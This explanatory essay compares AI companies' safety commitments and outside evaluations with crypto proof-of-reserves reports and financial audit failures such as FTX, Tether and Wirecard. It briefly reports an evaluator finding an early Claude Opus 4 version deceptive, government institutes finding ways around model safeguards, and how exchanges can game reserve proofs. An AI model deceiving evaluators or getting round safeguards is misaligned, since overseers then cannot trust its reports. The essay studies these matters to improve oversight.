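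xAI published a document in time, but marked it as a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. That date passed without any announcement from the company, and the finished framework appeared in August 2025. In July xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, with no safety report. One of its advisers said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published results only in August, after researchers at rival companies had complained in public. It had never signed the 2023 commitments, so it was not breaking their promise to report on every significant new model.

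Google had signed the Seoul commitments. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, available to the public, and about three weeks later published a first, short safety report. Google said that the release was experimental and that the report would come with general availability. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by outside testers.

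OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That may well have been true, since OpenAI had stronger models. But Google and OpenAI were both deciding for themselves which releases their commitments covered, and neither had agreed to let anyone else decide. Crypto exchanges had the same freedom to interpret codes that called for "reasonable steps."

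The delays were short and less serious than what happened at FTX. They still matter because the public had access to each model, but not its report, during the weeks when the report would have been most useful.

### Rewriting the promise to stop

The companies have treated their hardest promise, to hold back a model that they cannot make safe, differently. They changed the text.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had written a similar allowance into its own policy in October 2024. Both companies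 reasoned that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one more company offering it adds little risk.

That makes sense for a single company looking at a single rival. It works less well when several companies adopt it, because the least careful developer can then loosen everyone's requirements. If one company releases a model that helps with biological weapons and has almost no safeguards, a second may lower its own protections to somewhere above that level, and a third can cite both to justify lowering its own.

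Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its original Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the stricter measures in the second group. In exchange, the company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of those reports, and a published list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

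He may be right. If one careful company stops and four others continue, the world still gets the dangerous models and loses a developer that might have handled them better. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it. Anyone who relied on the original policy needed it to hold when competitors were moving fast, since a company that is far ahead can easily wait.

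Both companies announced these changes and gave reasons, whereas FTX broke its promise in secret, which is far worse. California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though they can still rewrite them.

### Whether cheap promises do better

If companies mainly keep the promises that are easy to keep or help them sell, they should score high on those and low on the rest. The table shows some of Wang and colleagues' results. The last column adds a judgment, not taken from their study, about how each promise burdens or benefits the companies.

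| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | What it costs or brings the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | Works as advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a government consortium was enough |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 | Cheap, and useful if a customer misuses the model |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | May help competitors |
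| Test for all the risks on the list | 2 | Needs specialists in several fields |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Gives officials access to models for testing |
| Run a program against insider threats | 1 | Costs money and trust among staff |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 | Cheap, and good publicity |

For the most part, companies did well on promises that doubled as marketing or only required signing up, and badly on those that required spending money or giving outsiders access. Labeling AI-generated images fits this pattern. The eight companies whose models produce images or sound averaged 84% on that commitment, and six of them sat on the steering committee of the industry's own labeling standard.

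The last row does not fit at all. It is hard to believe that Google and Microsoft had supported no effort to explain AI to the public, so the zero probably reflects a strict reading of a vague phrase. The low score for insider threats has the problem already described, that companies have reasons to keep such programs quiet.

Programs that reward outsiders for reporting flaws are a cleaner test of whether companies kept their pledges. A company has to advertise such a program or nobody will take part, so secrecy cannot explain a missing one. The average score was 34%, and eight companies got zero. Salesforce had a program but did not say that it covered AI. These programs are fairly cheap and useful to the companies, so cost is evidently only part of what makes a promise hard to keep. Companies may have neglected this one because it invites strangers to find embarrassing faults.

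Later events support the general idea more strongly than the scores do. Most large developers published a safety framework, which takes some staff time, but two of the leading companies qualified or withdrew the promise to stop, and stopping could cost billions. OpenAI also made an expensive promise that anyone could have measured. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research, *Fortune* cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to that amount.

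AI companies do sometimes hold back, in at least one case when it must have been costly. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues report, and Sam Altman said the next day that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI halted the rollout because of a pledge or because a bad release would have cost it more.

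On this record, the signatories of the Accord will probably meet the December 31 deadlines. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily name a team and hire an auditor, and both steps bring good publicity. Keeping the commitments will be harder when an auditor finds that the controls on a finished model do not work and the company has to decide whether to delay the model. The Accord calls for the company to fix such problems, but the dates agreed in December do not include a deadline for doing so.

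## What a reserve report proves and what it leaves out

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other crypto exchanges wanted evidence that their coins were still there, much as the public now wants evidence that AI companies' safety controls work. Many exchanges responded with a *proof of reserves*, which shows that an exchange controls certain assets and sometimes compares them with a list of what it owes its customers. The mathematics behind the better versions is sound, and the problems have mostly come from what the firms left out of the proof.

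### How the proof works

Suppose an exchange has four customers, who hold only bitcoin. It owes Ana 10 coins, Ben 20, Chloe 30 and Dev 40, so it needs 100.

The exchange first has to show that it controls the coins it claims to hold. Anyone can look up how much bitcoin an address on the blockchain holds, but not who controls it. So the exchange publishes its addresses and signs a dated message with the private key for each one, the secret number that lets its holder spend the coins. Without the signatures, the exchange could list addresses that belong to someone else. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes another method, in which the exchange signs a transaction that would spend all its coins but adds one invalid input so that the payment can never go through.

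*Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that a list of wallets doesn't prove that an exchange can pay its customers, because the exchange must also prove how much they deposited. Exchanges usually do this with a *Merkle tree*, as the bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed. The tree relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find other data that gives that code.

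1. For each customer, the exchange hashes an account number, a random secret and the balance. Each result is a "leaf", which carries the balance as a label.
2. It pairs the leaves and hashes each pair, balances included. Ana and Ben together give a code labeled 30, and Chloe and Dev give one labeled 70.
3. It hashes those two results in the same way. The final code, called the root, has the label 100.
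4. It publishes the root where everyone will see the same one, next to the total in its wallets.
5. Each customer checks that the root includes his or her balance.

```
                 root: 100
               /           \
             30             70
            /  \           /  \
        Ana 10  Ben 20  Chloe 30  Dev 40
```

To let Chloe check, the exchange sends her the code and label for Dev's leaf (40) and for the Ana–Ben pair (30). She works out her own leaf from her balance, combines it with Dev's to get 70, then combines the result with the Ana–Ben pair to get 100. If the resulting code matches the published root, her 30 coins are in the total, and the exchange can't later shrink her balance without changing the root. Even at an exchange with a million accounts, a customer needs only about 20 codes to check.

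The scheme has two weaknesses that better cryptography can fix. Chloe has learned that another customer holds 40 coins, and an exchange could lower the total to 70 by inventing a customer with a balance of minus 30. In a small tree, the neighboring customer would see the negative number, but only if that neighbor is real and checks.

Provisions, an academic design summarized in *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol*, deals with both problems. The exchange publishes each balance in a sealed form that outsiders can add up but not read. It also seals the binary digits of each balance separately. A number written in ordinary binary digits cannot be negative, so this rules out the invented debtor. The exchange then proves that its assets at least equal its debts to customers, without revealing either figure. This is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true while keeping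 the data behind it private.

### How to pass with 30 coins missing

Now suppose the exchange has only 70 coins. It can still produce a proof that looks perfect.

An exchange could borrow 30 coins for the evening, and the signatures would still be genuine. PCAOB staff have warned about this trick. Two exchanges could also take turns lending each other the same coins. Provisions includes an optional step that lets exchanges show they are not counting the same assets, but it works only if both take part at the same time. It can't detect coins borrowed from a lender that publishes no proofs, such as a trading firm.

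A second method is to leave out debts to anyone who is not a customer. The exchange might have bought the missing 30 coins with a bank loan and pledged all 100 to the bank as collateral. The tree would still add up, and every customer would find the right balance in it. But if the exchange failed, the bank would take its share first.

Or the exchange could drop Chloe from the tree. The total would then be 70, the same amount its wallets hold. Ana, Ben and Dev would still find their balances, and only Chloe could discover the omission.

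At a large exchange, the chance that somebody notices missing accounts depends on how many there are and how likely customers are to check. If the exchange omits *k* accounts, and each owner checks with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that at least one finds out is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If each owner has a 1% chance of checking, this is about 39% for 50 missing accounts and over 99% for 500.

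A dishonest exchange, however, would not omit accounts at random. It would leave out a few large accounts, or dormant ones whose owners have forgotten about them. If only one owner in a thousand checks, the chance of catching any of 50 omissions falls to 5%. A customer who finds her account missing also has to persuade other people that the exchange owes her anything, and the exchange may say she is mistaken.

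*LPOR* (2026) proposes publishing every balance, with a code in place of each customer's name, so that anyone can add up the liabilities. With an ordinary Merkle tree, outsiders see only hashes and have to trust the exchange's total. A public list would make arithmetic tricks and negative balances obvious. It would not reveal accounts that the exchange left out, so customers would still have to check that their own were listed. Some large holders might also be recognizable from their balances alone.

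### Tether's well-timed money

Tether issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, a token meant to always be worth one dollar. In the summer of 2017, there were rumors that Tether was struggling to keep USDT at that price. The company hired an accounting firm, Friedman LLP, to verify its cash as of the evening of September 15. ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey* reports that only hours earlier, Tether had opened a new bank account and received $382 million from Bitfinex, a crypto exchange under the same management.

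The money Friedman counted was there, but New York's attorney general found that from June 1 until the day of the count, Tether had held less than a dollar per token in its own bank account. According to the settlement quoted in The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million*, some of the money was in an account that Tether's general counsel controlled, and Bitfinex owed Tether the rest.

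A year later, on November 1, 2018, Tether published a letter from a bank in the Bahamas confirming its balance, and the next day it began moving hundreds of millions of dollars to Bitfinex. Tether's own bank accounts then again held less than a dollar for every token, according to the settlement quoted in Blockworks' *Tether’s Settlement With the NYAG a ‘Positive’ For Industry*.

Tether and Bitfinex paid $18.5 million in 2021 without admitting wrongdoing. Their lawyer stressed that the attorney general had not found that Tether ever issued tokens without backing. This point has some merit, because a debt from Bitfinex is also an asset. But it was a poor asset to rely on. The US derivatives regulator later found that Tether sent Bitfinex reserve money when the exchange needed help with a "liquidity crisis", which is when a lender should worry about being repaid.

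The CFTC (2021) found that Tether's accounts held enough ordinary currency to back its tokens, as it had promised, on only 27.6% of days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. The reserves included at least 29 arrangements with third parties that were not documented in a contract. Tether had also promised regular professional audits but had not completed any. It paid a $41 million penalty.

The CFTC also noted that Tether chose the date of the accountant's review in advance. An accountant who visited on one random day in that period would have had a 72% chance of finding a shortfall. Three random visits would have raised the chance to about 98%, without any cryptography.

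### Binance and Mazars

Two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Binance, the largest crypto exchange, had its bitcoin holdings examined by the South African arm of Mazars, an international accounting firm. Mazars reported in December 2022 that Binance controlled 582,486 bitcoin, enough to cover 97% of its customers' balances of 597,602.

The report also gave a more favorable figure of 101%. Customers had borrowed about 21,860 bitcoin from Binance, and subtracting these loans from what Binance owed brought its debts below its assets. That is reasonable if the borrowers had put up good collateral, but the collateral consisted of other tokens, and the report covered only bitcoin.

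Binance had hired Mazars only to perform agreed-upon procedures, so Mazars gave no opinion and did not examine Binance's other debts or internal controls. Nine days after the report appeared, Mazars suspended this kind of work for all its crypto clients, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports. The web page that hosted the reports also went offline.

None of this means that the coins were missing. Binance's customers were able to withdraw about $6 billion over three days that month. When Binance pleaded guilty to breaking US money-laundering law a year later, prosecutors did not allege that customer funds were missing. But surviving a run is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exchange that is 10% short can pay the first 90% of its customers in full, leaving nothing for those who ask last.

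### TrueUSD's dollars

The company behind TrueUSD, another stablecoin, said that dollars or their equivalent backed every token. In September 2024 the SEC charged TrueCoin, the original issuer, and its affiliate TrustToken with misleading investors. By March 2022, according to the SEC, more than $500 million of the reserves was in a speculative offshore fund. The companies learned in autumn 2022 that the fund was having trouble paying money out, but they kept telling buyers that the tokens were fully backed. By September 2024, 99% of the reserves were in the fund. The companies settled without admitting or denying the charges, and each paid a penalty of $163,766.

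Outside accountants had been attesting to TrueUSD's reserves for much of this time, in some periods every day. More frequent checks would have helped Tether's customers, but they made little difference for TrueUSD. Somebody could produce a statement showing a large enough balance, but buyers needed to know whether a stake in that fund should count as a dollar.

US officials had warned about such reports in 2023. In its March advisory, the PCAOB raised the problem of borrowed assets and noted that it does not inspect proof-of-reserves engagements and that no uniform rules govern how accountants perform them. That July, the SEC's chief accountant added that a review of only part of a crypto firm's business might not give investors reasonable assurance. Both warnings came while the TrueUSD money was already in the fund.

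### What these reports are good for

The best argument for proof of reserves is that FTX would have struggled to provide it. The *Financial Times* reported that a balance sheet FTX showed investors just before its bankruptcy listed $1.4 billion in bitcoin owed to customers and no bitcoin among its assets. To pass even a basic test, Bankman-Fried would have had to borrow that much bitcoin overnight or leave out many customers, several of whom were professional traders who might well have checked whether their balances were included. A reserve report is therefore useful because it is hard for a fraudulent firm to pass, even though it cannot establish that a firm is honest.

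Supporters are also right that the technology is improving. Exchanges can now prove that no balance is negative without revealing anyone's account. Some exchanges that used to publish reports irregularly now publish them every month, and each additional report makes it more expensive for an exchange to keep borrowing the coins it lacks.

A recent test came in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The exchange suspended withdrawals and promised to replace the coins from its own funds. On October 31 Binance (2026) announced that it had covered 90% of the loss and taken a new snapshot of its reserves. Binance said the ten tokens in the snapshot, including bitcoin and ether, were all fully backed. Customers could not check this immediately because the zero-knowledge proof needed 40 to 50 hours of computing and was expected around November 3.

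The ten tokens were also the ones that Binance had finished replacing. The missing 10% was all in other, less widely traded tokens, so the proof covered none of it. Binance disclosed this, and it makes sense to verify the finished part first. But a customer who saw only a successful proof could easily have concluded that everything was back. By November 5, Binance said it had replaced 98% of the coins, but Daodu (2026), in *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins*, still called Binance's biggest proof unverifiable.

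Binance had been publishing proofs of reserves for almost four years by then. They had no bearing on whether its wallets were secure.

### The GENIUS Act

The United States has replaced voluntary reports with a legal duty for stablecoins, though not for exchanges. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, limits who may issue a dollar stablecoin and requires licensed issuers to hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens. The reserves must be held in cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities maturing within 93 days, and a few similar assets. Issuers may not lend out or pledge the reserves, with narrow exceptions.

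The issuer must publish a monthly report of how many tokens are in circulation and what its reserves consist of. A registered accounting firm must examine the report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it to the regulator. They face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false report. Issuers with more than $50 billion in tokens must also publish annual financial statements that are audited to the PCAOB's standards and disclose dealings with related companies.

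If these rules had applied in the United States earlier, neither TrueUSD's fund nor the debt that Bitfinex owed Tether would have qualified as a reserve asset. A month-end report still covers only one date, which everybody knows in advance, but a public supervisor can now inspect the issuer on any other day of the month.

The agencies responsible for the GENIUS Act's stablecoin rules missed their July 2026 deadline, according to The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will license many of the issuers, finished first. Its final rule, released on October 21, covers reserves, redemption, audits and reports but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*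 (2026). The Federal Reserve did not ask for comments on its own version until late September, according to Campbell's *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, whether or not the remaining agencies have finished their rules.

### Tether gets its audit

Tether had long said that the big accounting firms would not audit it because they feared for their reputations. In August 2026 it announced a full audit. *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) reports that KPMG's US firm confirmed it had given an unqualified opinion, the best result available, on the 2025 accounts of Tether International, the group's issuing company in El Salvador. The work included weeks of handling gold bars in a Swiss vault. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Tether has the gold* that KPMG had found $6.8 billion more in reserves than in liabilities,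 and that this should end the theory that Tether does not properly back its tokens.

It largely does for the end of 2025, since being wrong about a company this prominent would do KPMG serious harm. The result also makes Tether's earlier reports more credible. According to Tether, an attestation by the accounting firm BDO had put the excess at $6.3 billion for the same date, and the audit found slightly more.

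But outsiders cannot work out where the extra half billion came from, because Tether has published neither the accounts nor KPMG's opinion letter. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* adds that KPMG followed the standards for private companies, not the PCAOB standards that the GENIUS Act sets for licensed US issuers. The unpublished pages would presumably describe any loans to related companies, which were the problem in 2017 and 2018.

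Tether plans annual audits alongside its quarterly attestations, according to COIN360 (2026). The latest attestation, for September 30, 2026, lists $191.45 billion in assets and about $183.5 billion in liabilities. The assets include $19.1 billion in gold, $14.2 billion in secured loans and $8.4 billion in bitcoin, as the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026) reports. The GENIUS Act does not accept these three items as reserves. Without them, Tether would have at most $150 billion to back $183.5 billion, so it could not get a US license for USDT with these reserves. It launched a separate coin, USAT, for the American market in January 2026. From July 2028, US platforms may offer foreign stablecoins only if their issuers meet standards comparable to US ones.

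A reserve report can go out of date quickly. Tether's cushion of $7.95 billion would disappear if gold and bitcoin both fell by 29%. After the Binance theft, bitcoin dropped from the $83,600 used in the report to below $77,000, which took more than $600 million off the value of Tether's holding. This loss was a small part of the cushion, but it happened within about a month, before the next report was due.

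In early November, Tether's chief executive said that the company owned 150,000 bitcoin, 50,000 more than its reserve report showed (Daodu, 2026, *Tether Says It Holds 150,000 Bitcoin*). Both numbers may be right, since the report covers only one company and the rest of the bitcoin could belong to another part of the group. In that case the report left out an asset, and a report that covers only one company could just as easily leave out a debt owed elsewhere in the group.

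### Four questions for any report

A reader can learn a lot from the report by asking four questions, though who pays the auditor matters too. The questions apply equally to the audits that AI companies have promised.

1. **Which claim did the auditor test?** Mazars tested a claim about bitcoin, and many readers took it as a claim about Binance. An AI auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its safety framework. That is different from confirming that the model cannot help someone make a biological weapon.
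2. **Against which criteria?** TrueUSD's reserves looked sufficient as long as a share in a risky fund counted as a dollar. If AI auditors use the minimum standards that each signatory of the Accord is writing for itself, a clean report will mean only that the company followed its own rules.
3. **Over what period?** Tether picked the evening. An AI company that lets auditors examine a model shortly before release, then updates it a month later, has a report on a model that the public no longer uses. The Accord calls for controls during training as well as after release, so one visit would miss most of what they are supposed to do.
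4. **From whose data?** Binance supplied the list of what it owed its customers. An AI auditor can run its own tests on the model or read the company's summary of tests that its staff ran, and the summary will not mention a model that the company chose not to disclose. Chloe could at least look for her own 30 coins. Someone who uses a chatbot has nothing comparable to check.

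## Who hires the auditor, in finance and in AI

A company that needs an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The people who rely on the report, such as customers and lenders, have no contract with the auditor and no say in whether it is rehired. An auditor that reports bad news therefore upsets the only party that can hire it again.

Suppose an accounting firm earns $300,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. If reporting a serious problem would lose the client, reporting it would cost the firm $3 million. If the firm keeps quiet and the problem comes out anyway, lawsuits and penalties will cost it $20 million. Keeping quiet therefore costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 15%.

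Accounting firms reply that they depend on their reputations. A big firm has thousands of clients, who all pay partly for its good name, so it would be foolish to risk that name for one fee. This is a good argument about the firm as a whole, but it is weaker for the partner in charge of the audit, who may owe much of his or her standing to one large client and could retire before a problem becomes public. It also assumes that the auditor knows about the problem. An auditor can avoid finding out by not looking very hard, which saves money and doesn't require lying.

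Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also required a committee of the board, rather than the managers, to hire the auditor. FTX never listed its shares, so these rules did not apply to it.

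### FTX's two auditors

FTX hired two American audit firms. Armanino audited the US exchange, and Prager Metis audited the international exchange, which held most of the customers' money. Neither audited Alameda, the trading company that spent the customers' money.

Prager Metis issued two audit reports on FTX between February 2021 and April 2022 and stated that it had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The SEC (2024) alleged that this was false, that the firm had not properly considered whether it had the skills and staff for the job and, most significantly, that it had not understood the extra risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. The complaint, quoted in Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*, said that the partner in charge "fundamentally did not understand FTX" and blamed the firm's "rush to accept FTX as an audit client".

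It was public knowledge that Bankman-Fried owned both businesses, so an auditor already had reason to ask what one owed the other. The almost complete lack of records was another warning.

Prager Metis settled without admitting the allegations. It paid $745,000, about $1 for every $10,700 missing from FTX, and accepted limits on taking new audit clients. On the same day, it settled an older SEC case for $1 million in penalties and $205,000 in repaid earnings and interest. In that case, the SEC alleged that the firm's contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and exams included indemnification clauses, under which a client promises to cover some of the auditor's losses. An auditor that can pass on the cost of its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, and the SEC does not consider such an auditor independent.

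In the FTX case, the SEC alleged negligence, not that FTX had bought a favorable opinion. But a company that chooses its own auditor can choose one that won't understand the business, and customers will see only that it has audited accounts. FTX may not have had many better options, since the largest accounting firms were wary of crypto clients.

Armanino said it stood by its work on the US exchange, though it stopped serving crypto clients after the collapse. The SEC's 2024 cases did not involve Armanino. It may have done a decent job auditing the US exchange, because most of the fraud ran through the international exchange and Alameda. But John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court he had substantial concerns about the audited accounts.

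### EY and the missing €1.9 billion

EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, audited Wirecard for about a decade. Wirecard reported large profits from payments that partner companies in Asia supposedly processed on its behalf. It said a trustee held its share of the money in bank accounts in Singapore.

Auditors normally check a bank balance by writing to the bank and having it reply to them directly, because the client can forge a reply that passes through its hands. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly about the accounts, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

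By then Wirecard claimed that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate after press reports of fraud, said in April 2020 that it could not verify the balances. In June the two banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the account documents were false. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

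EY said it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud with participants around the world, which even a robust audit might not uncover. This is partly true, since Wirecard's helpers produced convincing forgeries. But auditors write to banks directly because clients sometimes forge documents, and the banks answered quickly when somebody finally asked the right people there.

In 2023, too late to help Wirecard's investors, the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing the company's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest, and fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban and the loss of clients such as Commerzbank probably hurt EY more than its fine, which was small compared with the roughly €1.9 billion that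 did not exist.

### An experiment in Gujarat

It is hard to tell from scandals how much damage the conflict of interest does, because EY might have been just as careless if somebody else had paid it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this conflict in their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

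In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution several times a year. The reports went to the state's pollution regulator, which could order a plant to close. Working with the regulator, the economists studied 473 plants for two years, beginning in 2009. They left 240 under the existing system and randomly picked 233 for a new one with four changes:

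1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
3. A separate technical team went back to the plant to repeat a random sample of the readings, about a fifth of them. The economists called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

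If an auditor invented ten readings, the chance that the team would repeat at least one of them was about 89%.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors often made them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from accurate reporting.

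Because plants got the new system at random, we can be confident that the changes as a package caused the improvement. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted better auditors. It also shows that the auditors working under both systems knew how to measure pollution, but the old rules gave them a reason not to do it properly.

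The Gujarat trial cannot show which of the changes caused the improvement. No group of plants got random assignment without back-checks, or back-checks without central payment. The accuracy bonus was added a year after the rest, which hints at its effect, but other things may have changed between the two years. The trial therefore does not prove that changing who pays is enough. Back-checks alone might have achieved most of the improvement, or the higher fee might have mattered more than its source.

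The plants also had reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the regulator received the reports and could act on them. Honest reports might not have reduced pollution if only the plants' managers had seen them.

### What outsiders have seen inside AI companies

The best-known outside evaluators of AI models depend less on fees than accountants do. The research organization METR said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies had given it free use of their models. But METR needs access to the models to test them, and a company can withhold access as easily as it can withhold a fee.

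*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. A few got early or deeper access, under confidential contracts that differed from case to case. Each evaluation covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them. Some companies' safety reports mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

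OpenAI gave METR relatively generous access for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR had the model for about four weeks before release and could read some of its reasoning. OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive people, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in its own safety report and said it had since changed the model. It was not required to publish the advice. Apollo Research (2026) points out that companies also grant access before release voluntarily.

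Government institutes in Britain and the United States have had some of the deepest access to AI labs' models. In late 2024 they published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 both companies let the institutes test models with some safeguards removed and explained how the safeguards worked, and the institutes found several ways around them. Much of the detail stayed private. UK AISI, the British institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and it is sensible to conclude no more than that from one.

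Anthropic went much further in the autumn of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace.

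METR published its first results from this arrangement on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is awkward for an outside evaluator to say about a company whose offices it works in, and both sides deserve credit that it was published.

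Readers can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important ones in general terms.

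Financial audits also keep most of the evidence private. An auditor's opinion on a large company is usually a few pages long, and the public never sees the files behind it. But if the company's shares trade in the United States, the PCAOB can inspect those files and punish an auditor whose work doesn't support the opinion. No public body has that power over METR, so trust in the redacted parts depends on METR's reputation.

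Working inside the company can also make auditors reluctant to criticize it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticize their friends.

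Amodei's comparison with banks gives some support to this worry. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, in which interviewees said that some supervisors had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. Those supervisors had legal powers and a public employer, and a bank could not ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic presumably could ask METR to leave.

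Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. That access makes it difficult for auditors to keep their distance from the people they audit. Rotating the auditors every year or two might help, but new ones would have to be trained.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now leads a nonprofit devoted to AI auditing, wants more systematic scrutiny. He and his coauthors define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and assesses its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices.

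The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an auditor's conclusion. They were proposed because "audit" can mean anything from three weeks with a chatbot to years inside a company.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model and its reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
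| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of how the main systems work inside; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses that the whole industry shares | Possibly early 2027 |
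| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed; buildings, at short notice; the hardware itself | Very little, if it works as intended | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at AAL-2 could report that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. Brundage and his coauthors recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

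They want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one model can mislead. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more capable internal model that hardly anyone monitors. It may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but leave the model weights easy to steal. Armanino's work on FTX's US exchange could mislead in the first of these ways, because the money was disappearing elsewhere in the group.

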